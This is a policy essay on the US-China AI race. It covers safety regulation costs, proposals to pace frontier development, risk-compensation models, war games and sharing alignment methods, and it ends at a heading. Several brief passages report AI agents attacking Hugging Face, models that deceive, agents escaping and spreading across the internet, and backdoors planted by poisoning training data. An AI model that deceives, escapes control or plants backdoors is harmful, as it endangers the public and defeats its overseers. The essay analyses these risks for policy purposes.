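Carelessness also causes delays. According to Parrack, OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled model release. It also had to notify more than 100 organisations about the behaviour of its agents. Safety work that slowed development by 10% but prevented such setbacks could save as much time as it used within a year. However, it might not have prevented OpenAI's setbacks, and one company's losses are a small sample.

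### Whether safety rules cost enough to matter

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the safety rules American legislators have seriously considered impose too small a burden to decide the AI race. He is referring to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic risks and protect whistleblowers.

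Alexander puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, at $5 million and $15 million. From these he guesses that similar testing would cost OpenAI $25 million. Training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the testing would add at most a thousandth to the cost. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He allows another 1% for the rules that safety advocates want next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. At 2% in total, a country that could otherwise train a model 10 times as large as its rival's could train one about 9.8 times as large.

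His division is right, since 10 ÷ 1.02 is 9.8. He also estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If each further tenfold increase is worth the same, a 2% rise in cost sets a developer back by three to six days. Alexander allows for being wrong by a factor of ten and for there being ten such burdens. Ten rules that each added 10% of the original cost would double the cost of training, which by the same method would set a developer back by 3.6 to 7.2 months. This could use up most or all of the lead measured in 2026, so his argument depends on the rules staying cheap.

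Spending is also a poor measure of how much of a lead safety work uses up. If a law makes a developer hold a finished model for two months, the developer loses up to two months of its use, even if the tests cost almost nothing. The people Alexander consulted named delay as one of the main burdens, and a percentage of the training budget may not reflect it. His figure of one to two years for the lead is also well above what testers have measured, so each lost week uses up a larger share of the lead than his figures imply.

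None of the bills Alexander discusses would impose a delay of months, and he is right that loosening export controls would shrink America's lead far more than these rules would. He worries more about laws that burden the users of AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, would make schools, hospitals and businesses assess their systems every year for algorithmic discrimination. He expects China to accept somewhat weaker models and try to win by putting them into factories, drones and government offices sooner. A law that discouraged thousands of small American organisations from using AI would help that strategy, and estimates of training costs would leave out this effect.

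Alexander adds that safety rules might even help the United States. SB 53 encourages protection against spies, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. American caution could also strengthen Chinese officials who want caution, though that would benefit both countries. He also thinks small rules now could prevent much harsher ones after a disaster. OpenAI's troubles in 2026 give this last point some support, because the company had to stop work even without a new law.

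### Spending the lead on alignment

Some people inside the AI companies now want a slowdown much larger than Alexander's 2%. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei proposed that developers slow down and use the time to work on alignment.

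Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people much or act on their own. Researchers can now learn a great deal by studying models that do both. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also feels urgency because, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage, he fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

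Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that others could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic has committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of progress. Governments would help them, because competition between companies makes some of these agreements legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

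Amodei claims that coordinated pacing would preserve both the companies' commercial advantage and the American lead. The commercial claim is easy to accept, because a company loses nothing to a competitor that slows down equally. But an agreement among American companies does not bind Chinese ones. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. That lead is now roughly four to eight months, well short of the year or two he wants.

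China could make up the difference by slowing down too. In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (AEI, 2026), Hal Brands makes this a requirement and calls for serious efforts to secure reciprocal Chinese restraint. Washington could also try to lengthen the lead. According to The Decoder, Anthropic expects it to reach 12 to 24 months if the government closes the gaps in its chip controls and acts against distillation. Amodei wants to spend about that much time, but using the whole lead would leave no margin. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he more cautiously suggested using perhaps six months of a two-year lead for safety. The same proportion of a six-month lead would be six weeks.

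*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for a law. The most concrete is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a reply from the AI Futures Project, uses the group's forecasting model to estimate the resulting delay. The estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model.

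| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic has promised to try the 14-day version. Lifland also estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued. These estimates are medians from very wide ranges. If they are roughly right, the longer waiting period would use a quarter to a half of today's lead before AI research is fully automated. By the second milestone, it could use the whole lead, unless China adopted the rule too or had less to copy.

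### What a lead in models is worth

A government should care about losing months of lead only to the extent that those months give it power. Amodei warns that Chinese projects could use a lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop but, like Stokes, doubts that better AI gives a country power by itself. A country with a better model still has to mine minerals, build drones and train the units that fly them.

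Bauschard wants anyone who warns about a Chinese lead to say which capability China would have, whether the United States could counter it, and how long the advantage would last. Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised a similar doubt in reply to Alexander, and one asked whether a Chinese victory would mean killer drones or just importing language models.

If a six-month lead in models brings little power, a country loses little by slowing down and using that lead for safety work. But it also gains little from alignment methods that put its models six months ahead, which weakens the strategic case for alignment. Brose can reject this conclusion because he expects self-improving AI to turn a small lead into a huge one. Bauschard replies that if AI becomes powerful enough to matter more than factories and armies, nobody should assume that the United States will still control it.

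A very large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might attack Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before it succeeded.

### How long alignment takes

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks the whole plan gives alignment too little time. Amodei wrote in November that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland replies that making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has. He does not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an agreement with China. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly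 as the United States could without losing.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it.

Their disagreement about China is largely about how long alignment will take. If it needs six more months of work, the United States could probably finish within its current lead, without China slowing down. If it needs 18 months, the United States would first have to lengthen its lead or get China to slow down too. If it needs ten years, no lead would be long enough, and only an agreement with China could provide the time.

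The evidence is inconclusive. Claude has found fixes for specific failures, which gives some support to Amodei's optimism. But alignment training generalises poorly and monitoring is declining, which supports Lifland's view. Researchers also can't test a method on superintelligent AI before somebody builds it.

Amodei and Lifland may disagree less than they seem to, because alignment work can reduce risk long before it is finished. If the risk of a disaster starts at 20% and each month of work removes a twentieth of the remaining risk, it falls to about 15% after six months, 6% after two years and under 1% after five years. These numbers are invented, but with figures like them, Amodei would be right that a year or two of work greatly reduces the risk, and Lifland that making it very small takes much longer.

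The example also suggests that a country should use some of its lead for safety work even if it cannot finish that work. The first month removes one percentage point of risk, while a month of work after two years removes only 0.3 points. Giving up a month probably also becomes more dangerous as the lead shrinks. With an eight-month lead, the United States could give up one month and still be well ahead. Giving up the last month could put China in front, and everyone's safety would then depend on how careful Chinese developers were.

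## How better safety methods change a race

A country with a better safety method can use it to reduce its risk, or to deploy more powerful systems at the same risk as before. Only the second use gives the country much power over a rival. The choice depends partly on what the rival does, and researchers have studied it with mathematical models, an experiment and war games.

### Safety as a brake

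The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each competitor has a fixed capability *c*, which is how fast it could develop transformative AI without any precautions. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which represents how likely it is to avoid disaster. Precautions slow it down:

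*score = c − s*

The highest score wins the race, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the follower 0.6, and each cares only about winning safely. The follower can score 0.6 by dropping every precaution. The leader can therefore keep a safety level of about 0.3 and still win, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If the follower's capability were 0.8, the leader could keep a safety level of only 0.1, and the risk would be 90%.

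Suppose a new method halves the speed a developer loses for each unit of safety. The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.6, and the risk falls from 70% to 40%. If only the follower has the method, nothing changes. The leader wins in every case, so better safety methods make this race safer without shifting power. This result assumes that each side's capability is fixed, but real developers choose how capable a system to build and how widely to use it.

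### Turning safety into strength

Risk compensation means taking more risks because a safety improvement has made those risks less dangerous. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The essay suggests that RLHF may have had a similar effect, by making some AI companies comfortable releasing more capable models.

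A small example shows how this works. A racer picks a capability C between 0 and 1, and wins the race with probability C. It meets disaster with probability C/S, where S is the quality of its safety methods. Winning is worth 1 if no disaster follows, while losing and disaster are both worth 0. Its expected payoff is

*C × (1 − C/S)*

The racer's payoff is zero at C = 0 and C = S, and it peaks at C = S/2. With S = 1, the racer picks C = 0.5, which gives it a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of disaster. If S rises to 1.5, it picks C = 0.75. Its chance of winning rises to 75%, but the risk of disaster stays at 50% because the racer has used all of its new safety knowledge to compete harder.

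The result changes if disaster and losing are not equally bad. If disaster harms the racer by an amount D, the racer's best choice is C = (S − D)/2. The risk of disaster is then ½ × (1 − D/S), which rises as safety methods improve.

| The racer's view | Chance of winning, S = 1 → 1.5 | Disaster risk, S = 1 → 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Losing and disaster are equally bad | 50% → 75% | 50% → 50% |
| Disaster is worse (it costs 0.5, losing costs nothing) | 25% → 50% | 25% → 33% |
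| Losing is worse (it costs 1, disaster costs nothing) | 75% → 100% | 75% → 67% |

The middle row is the most surprising and probably the most realistic for a government that isn't desperate. A racer that fears disaster holds back a lot while its safety methods are poor, so it has a lot of restraint to give up when they improve. *Notes on risk compensation* reaches the same three results with a different formula and compares the middle case to aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

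But aviation later became much safer, because pilots gain little from flying more recklessly. The racer also reaches a ceiling, since C cannot exceed 1. In the middle row, the risk of disaster climbs to 40% at S = 2.5, where the racer is already using all the capability it can. Beyond that point, better methods only reduce the risk, which falls back to 25% at S = 4. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model, calls this ceiling the performance boundary. It concludes that safety research may help most when developers care little about safety, because they are already at the boundary and have no restraint to give up.

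The argument that alignment gives a state a strategic advantage relies on risk compensation. When a state trusts its AI more and so gives it more authority, it accepts risks it would previously have refused. If it used better alignment only to reduce accidents, it would avoid some losses but gain much less on its rival.

### When both sides have the method

Robert Trager, a political scientist, has developed several models of this tradeoff with different co-authors. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give one in which each racer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

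*performance = B × (compute for performance)^β*

*safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ*

A and B measure how good the racer's methods are, while α and β measure how quickly results improve with extra compute. θ, the steepness of the tradeoff, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. The safety figure is the odds that the racer does not cause a disaster, so 1 means a 50% chance and 3 means 75%. The racer's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' total performance. It gets a prize of 1 if it wins and neither side causes a disaster. If either side causes a disaster, both lose *d*. Each side also pays for its compute.

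The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. They find it by computer, but it can be worked out by hand if α and β are ½, θ is 1 and *d* is 0. The table starts with A and B at 1 for both states, then doubles A to represent a better safety method. The last row doubles B instead.

| Who has a better method | State 1's chance of winning the race | Disaster risk | State 1 wins safely | State 2 wins safely |
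|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| State 1 (safety) | 54% | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| Both (safety) | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| State 1 (performance) | 55% | 64% | 20% | 16% |

If both states have the safety method, each devotes about as much compute to safety as before and twice as much to performance. Because both improve equally, neither gains on the other. The risk of disaster would have fallen to 40% if they had kept dividing their compute as before, but competition removes about half of that benefit.

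If only State 1 has the safety method, it gains four percentage points in the race. This is a strategic advantage, but a small one for a method that doubles the odds of avoiding disaster at any given level of spending and performance. A better performance method gives State 1 about the same edge, but it helps mostly by hurting the rival, whereas the safety method raises State 1's chance of a safe victory without lowering the rival's.

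These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates for the United States or China. They are also sensitive to *d*. If a disaster harms each state as much as winning the prize would benefit it, giving both states the safety method lowers the risk only from 29.6% to 27.5%. With unchanged spending, the risk would fall to about 17%. As in the small example, racers that fear disaster more are more cautious to begin with, so the method has more caution to erode.

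More chips make a race safer only if the tradeoff is shallow enough. If both states double their compute for safety and for performance, the odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at ½, the odds rise by 19% when θ is ½, stay the same when θ is 1, and fall by 29% when θ is 2. The tradeoff was shallow for RLHF, which made models both easier to direct and more useful. It is probably steeper for an agent that needs wide access to do its job.

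Jensen and colleagues also ask which racer an outsider should help. A large enough subsidy to one side can make disaster as unlikely as the outsider wants, because that side can win easily and spend the rest on safety. But a small subsidy can reduce safety, and often does when the racer it helps is only somewhat more careful than its rival. A country's being more responsible is therefore not enough reason to help it get ahead.

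### Knowledge, enmity and frustrated followers

The models so far have each side choose once. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a race between two states that can wait and learn. It works as follows:

- Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and has a fixed chance of moving up a level after each period.
- In every period it either waits or uses some version of the technology. It can choose any capability up to its knowledge level.
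- The most capable version it can build carries a higher risk of disaster than a version one step below. A more capable version is also more likely to succeed.
- A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without failure or disaster.
- The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster costs both states 1. *e* is their enmity, which lies between 0 and 1.

Knowledge in this model is close to what advocates of alignment have in mind. A state that knows more can get the same capability more safely, or more capability at the same risk.

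The researchers vary the disaster risk of the most capable version and hold the weaker version's risk at 5%. The table uses their settings for low enmity (*e* = 0.3) and a race in which one state starts a level ahead. The last column follows from the model's rules.

| Risk each time a state uses its most capable version | What the states do | Risk that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait; if the follower catches up, both use the weaker version | 4% |
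| About 17–20% | The leader uses the weaker version and the follower waits; if tied, both use the most capable | 9–10% |
| Just under 17% | Both always use the most capable version | 18% |
| 5% | The same | 5% |

In the example, a safety advance that cut the risk of the most capable version from 21% to 16% would make the race more than four times as likely to end in disaster. Even cutting it to 5% would leave the race slightly more dangerous than before. These results arise partly because the example keeps the weaker version's risk at 5%, whereas a real advance would probably make both versions safer. Modeling Cooperation concludes from a related model that safety improvements are very unlikely to raise total risk in practice, though competition can still cancel their benefit. I put more weight on this weaker conclusion than on the example.

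Stafford and colleagues note that major powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. Making these weapons somewhat safer could persuade governments to field them while substantial risks remain, and militaries may already face this choice.

In this model, higher enmity never makes the race safer, but it does make safety research more likely to help. Bitter rivals will already be using their most powerful systems, so making those systems safer reduces the risk directly. Friendlier rivals are more cautious, and a small safety improvement may lead them to abandon that caution. If relations between Washington and Beijing are as bad as many American officials believe, that is a reason to expect alignment research to reduce the shared danger.

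The danger also depends on how far behind the follower is. A follower with almost no chance of winning gives up, and one that has caught up can compete without using its riskiest system. A follower in between is dangerous because it badly wants to avoid losing and its current technology is just good enough to win if it gambles. The leader may then take more risk as well, to finish the race before the follower causes a disaster. China's developers are only months behind, so they are closer to this dangerous middle than to giving up. On this model, a slightly longer American lead would not necessarily make the race safer, even if America used it carefully.

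Some historical evidence suggests that states accept shared risks to beat a rival. In 1942 some American physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the oceans, and the concern lasted until the first test in 1945. The United States built the weapon partly because it feared a German bomb. President Eisenhower later let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, although he knew this made it more likely that someone down the chain of command would do something foolish. In these cases leaders weighed victory against disaster much as the model assumes, but the cases don't show how a leader would respond to a better safety method.

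### When faster safety progress slows a race

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. It models two companies that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). A safety threshold advances at its own steady speed *g*, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparation. There is no risk while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

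Each company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α, and falls with its rival's at a rate β. For a constant disaster rate λ above the threshold, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race and cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between that figure and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, racing regardless of the rival is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

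With λ = 0.3, α = 2 and β = 1, the companies race if safety advances at half their top speed, because λ is below both cutoffs (0.5 and 1). At 80% of top speed, λ is between the cutoffs (0.2 and 0.4), so either outcome is possible. At 90%, λ is above both cutoffs (0.1 and 0.2), so the companies pace themselves. Faster safety progress favours pacing because a company that waits for safety gives up less growth.

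This result differs from those of the risk compensation models because they mostly consider a better method that a racer already has, which gives it more reason to take risks now. Fudenberg and Koh consider how fast safety will improve in future, and faster improvement gives companies more reason to wait. If the threshold suddenly jumped forward in their model, two pacing companies would race up to it and then slow down again. They would turn the whole improvement into capability, as the racer in the small example does, but the new capability would carry no risk. The result depends on both companies being able to recognise a safe level of capability, and nobody knows how to identify one for frontier AI.

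The race in their model also has no end. Both companies can keep earning profits as long as they avoid disaster, whereas in Trager's models one side wins and the loser cannot recover. Each company can see the other's progress and respond to it. Safety progress comes from outside the companies and protects both equally, so it cannot give either an advantage.

Fudenberg and Koh think that their results might also apply to the United States and China, though they model profit-maximising companies. Unlike companies, states compete for military power, and much of what one gains is a loss to its rival, which in the model means a β close to α. With β at 1.9 and *g* at half speed, the cutoffs become 0.05 and 1. Both pacing and racing are then possible across a very wide range of risks. Two equal rivals gain little by racing, but a state that slows down alone falls behind, so the outcome depends on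 what each expects the other to do.

Monitoring is also harder between states. If a rival can hide its progress for six months while safety advances at half speed, it can gain three months of full-speed progress before anyone responds. In the model, pacing at intermediate levels of risk lasts only if this delay is short enough. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), finds that trust matters as well. If each side has too little confidence that its rival is rational, and believes the rival might never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection can even do harm at moderate levels of trust, because each side may wait to see the other stop first.

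Greater danger also may not restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and a catastrophe would strike everyone. The players deploy early however bad the catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counters this kind of pessimism by arguing that a country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a government cannot treat its rival's speed as fixed when it decides how much safety to give up.

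*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares safety effort with limits on speed. In an illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories go from automating AI engineering to surpassing top scientists in 18 months, with an assumed 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. If every laboratory raises the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls to 54%. A shared rule limiting research speed lowers the risk to about 4% but stretches the period to 69 months. The comparison suggests that safety research can help a good deal even in a race, but leaves most of the danger that comes from speed. It also gives a reason to doubt that the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026 will slow American companies, since the accord requires safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

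### How people behave in a race

Modellers assume that racers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually choose. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a 100-point prize, and tied players split it.

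A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Even at the 90% maximum, a player could beat a rival who always chose Safe by choosing Unsafe in one of nine rounds, with only a 10% chance of a setback.

The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and these failed. Participants did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

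The finding in the paper's title, that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind, comes from an unplanned analysis and has fairly weak statistical support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 26%, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The effect also seemed to vanish or reverse for players who had just chosen Unsafe. A rival's behaviour was a better predictor. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had just done so.

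The experiment did not test risk compensation directly, but lowering the maximum risk is similar to giving both players a better safety method. Participants did not clearly choose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk fell from 90% to 60%, so they kept most of the benefit. They already chose Unsafe often at 90%, which left less room for compensation. This fits the idea that safety methods help most when racers are already taking a lot of risk.

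Unlike these participants, a state has advisers, intelligence services and months to decide. A disaster may also harm both its own citizens and its rival's, whereas a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk. The result is useful mainly as a warning about assuming that a rival is cutting corners. If people match a rival's risks even when doing so harms them, an American belief that China is cutting corners could lead America to cut corners too, whether or not the belief is true.

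### War games and attacks on the leader

A state that cannot win the race might attack the leader before it finishes. This possibility comes up often in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the race to build AI that could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024. Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. On each turn they choose policies and divide their research effort, partly in secret. The facilitator then decides the results, often with dice.

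In quite a few games, the team or alliance in second place attacked the front-runner to stop it from getting the most advanced AI first. The attacks ranged from hacking to military force, and in a few games the players used nuclear weapons. In around a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories. Facilitators almost always offered the team about to deploy such an AI a delay for safety reasons, but no team accepted. In the few games where the players agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, somebody usually cheated.

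The game is better evidence that a lead provokes attack than that a leader's attention to safety does. The account doesn't show that taking safety seriously made a leader a target, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that a state may attack partly because the other side's leading companies have taken too few precautions.

Under the payoffs in Stafford's model, better alignment can give the follower less reason to attack a leader that is about to use its AI. Suppose the follower loses 0.6 if the leader wins and 1 if there is a disaster. With a 50% chance of disaster, the follower expects to lose 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8. If better alignment cuts the chance of disaster to 10%, the expected loss falls to 0.64.

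There are two exceptions. If the follower thinks defeat would be worse than a shared disaster, as a government that expected to be overthrown might, better safety methods make the leader more threatening. With a loss of 1.5 from defeat, the follower's expected loss rises from 1.25 to 1.45. Better alignment could also be the reason the leader uses the AI at all. While the system is too unreliable to use, the follower can wait. Once the leader trusts it, the follower faces a new threat and may have little time to respond. This second exception is more worrying, because greater willingness to use AI is the strategic benefit claimed for alignment.

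War games are weak evidence of how likely such an attack is. The three facilitators designed the game, decided how each attack turned out, and later drew the lessons from memory and partial records. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included people who worked on AI or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The in-person games were in Europe, the United States and Singapore, so the players representing Beijing mostly showed what outsiders expect it to do. Players in all roles were spared the consequences of a real war, and a team that was losing on the last turn had little reason to hold back.

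The games can reveal a move that planners have missed. An American government that expects safer AI to secure its lead should also ask what China would do if it learned that the AI was ready to use. Washington might respond by protecting its data centres better, or by offering Beijing some assurance about how it would use the AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see such an assurance as critical, in the form of an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments.

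## Whether to share alignment methods with a rival

Washington could offer Beijing both an assurance about how it would use its AI and the methods that keep the AI under control. If alignment gives a state an advantage, sharing a method gives part of that advantage away. But keeping the method secret is also risky, because a badly aligned Chinese system could harm Americans too.

A simple rule compares the two. Let A be the value of the edge that the state gives up by sharing, H the harm it would suffer if its rival's AI caused a disaster, and r the amount by which sharing reduces the chance of that disaster. Sharing pays when

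*r × H > A*

If sharing gives up an advantage valued at 10, and a disaster would do harm valued at 1,000, sharing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point.

H includes only harm to the state that shares its methods. A Chinese logistics system that sends the Chinese army's fuel to the wrong place does not harm the United States. Chinese AI agents that escaped and spread across the internet could harm it a great deal, as could a Chinese warning system that mistook an American exercise for an attack. On a narrow view of its interests, the United States should want China to have methods that prevent failures that could harm Americans, but has little reason to help prevent those that harm only China.

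Risk compensation can make r very small. If China used the method to field more powerful systems at the same risk as before, the United States would lose its advantage and be no safer.

China might copy the method within a year even if the United States doesn't share it, but this matters less to the decision than it seems to. If the secret lasts six months instead of a year, that halves both the time the United States keeps its advantage and the time China's systems go without the method.

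### The lock on the bomb

Supporters of sharing often cite the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. The crew guarding the weapon does not have the code, so a thief or a rogue officer could take the weapon but not set it off.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. This was possible because both governments clearly gained from preventing an accidental war and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about American weapons, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), which cites political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study *Keep your enemies safer*.

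Washington was later less willing to share PALs. It refused to share them with China when China showed interest in the 1990s, and did not give them to Pakistan after 2001, though it helped Pakistan guard its weapons in other ways. Jeffrey Ding emphasises that the technology had become more complex. Engineers had built the newer locks deep into the warhead, so explaining one could reveal how the warhead worked, and fitting one to a foreign weapon would have required the two countries' weapons scientists to work closely together. Pakistani officials also reportedly feared that an American lock would contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

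Politics can end such cooperation even when the technology allows it. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago. According to NTI (2026), a nuclear security nonprofit, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject. Experts from the two countries still meet unofficially, most recently at the same centre in July 2026.

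The comparison with AI fails mainly because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. RLHF made language models much more useful as well as better behaved, so OpenAI helped its rivals build better products when it published the method. A lock can add to military power indirectly, since a government that trusts its bombs not to go off without orders can station more of them near the front. Alignment could have the same effect across a far wider range of tasks.

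A permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, is easier to check than an alignment method. Engineers can test whether the lock opens without the code, but nobody can yet show that an alignment method will work in unfamiliar conditions. A state that shared a flawed method could therefore give its rival false confidence. The American government also controlled its PALs, whereas companies develop most alignment methods and publish many of them. To withhold one, the government would have to stop the company from publishing it.

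### Which safety work carries the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, or expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in software the two sides build together. The researchers then rate four areas of work.

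| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help to the rival in particular | Exposure of other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
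| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they leave out the benefits of cooperation. None of the four areas covers training aligned models, which matters most to the strategic claim. Bucknall and colleagues cite RLHF as a safety technique that also improves performance, but they do not rate it.

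Some sharing happens without government help. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

### A training method, a test and an inspection

The first two risks are high for a training method that also raises capability. Whether to share it depends on how much it improves safety relative to capability. Sheehan, the Carnegie scholar, suggests that if a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. If AI doubles in capability every year, a 2% gain is worth about ten days of progress. The United States would already have the same gain, so sharing would bring China about ten days closer but not put it ahead.

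RLHF would probably have failed this test in 2022, because it made models much more useful. Anthropic's training on ethical dilemmas seems more likely to pass, since it greatly reduced misbehaviour and Anthropic reported no gain in capability. But nobody has a reliable way to measure "25% safer", so officials who favour or oppose sharing could choose whichever benchmark suits them.

A country that shares training data with a rival could sabotage the data, since a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, but it would have little opportunity to sabotage a written description of a method. A Chinese developer would therefore be wise to read an American paper and make its own data.

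An evaluation protocol is safer to share as long as it stays general. For example, the two governments could agree that every frontier model must be tested for the ability to design new pathogens, and on who should be told of a bad result. Such an agreement would mostly put common knowledge in writing, and it could easily improve safety on both sides.

Sharing the tests themselves carries more risk. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and their techniques can also make the model more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. A good test also gives anyone who wants a dangerous capability a way to measure progress towards it, and developers who have the questions can train a model to pass. The United States could therefore share the subjects and thresholds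 of its tests while keeping the questions and techniques secret. Early experiments suggest that one party can test another's model without either seeing the other's secrets, which would help if the method proved secure enough for governments.

A verification method lets one side check whether the other is keeping a promise, such as a limit on the compute it uses for a training run. It need not improve anyone's AI. Unlike the other two methods, it offers little advantage to a state that keeps it to itself. The United States cannot use a device that measures compute to check on China unless China allows the device into its data centres, and China will do so only if it understands the device well enough to trust it.

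The danger is that inspectors learn too much or that one side rigs the device. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the Open Skies Treaty limited what surveillance flights could reveal by allowing only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To prevent rigging, they suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements during the Cold War. However, methods for checking compute are still at an early stage, and they would have to withstand a government that could tamper with its own machines. Most proposals for both rivals to slow AI development would depend on such methods.

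### The case for publishing

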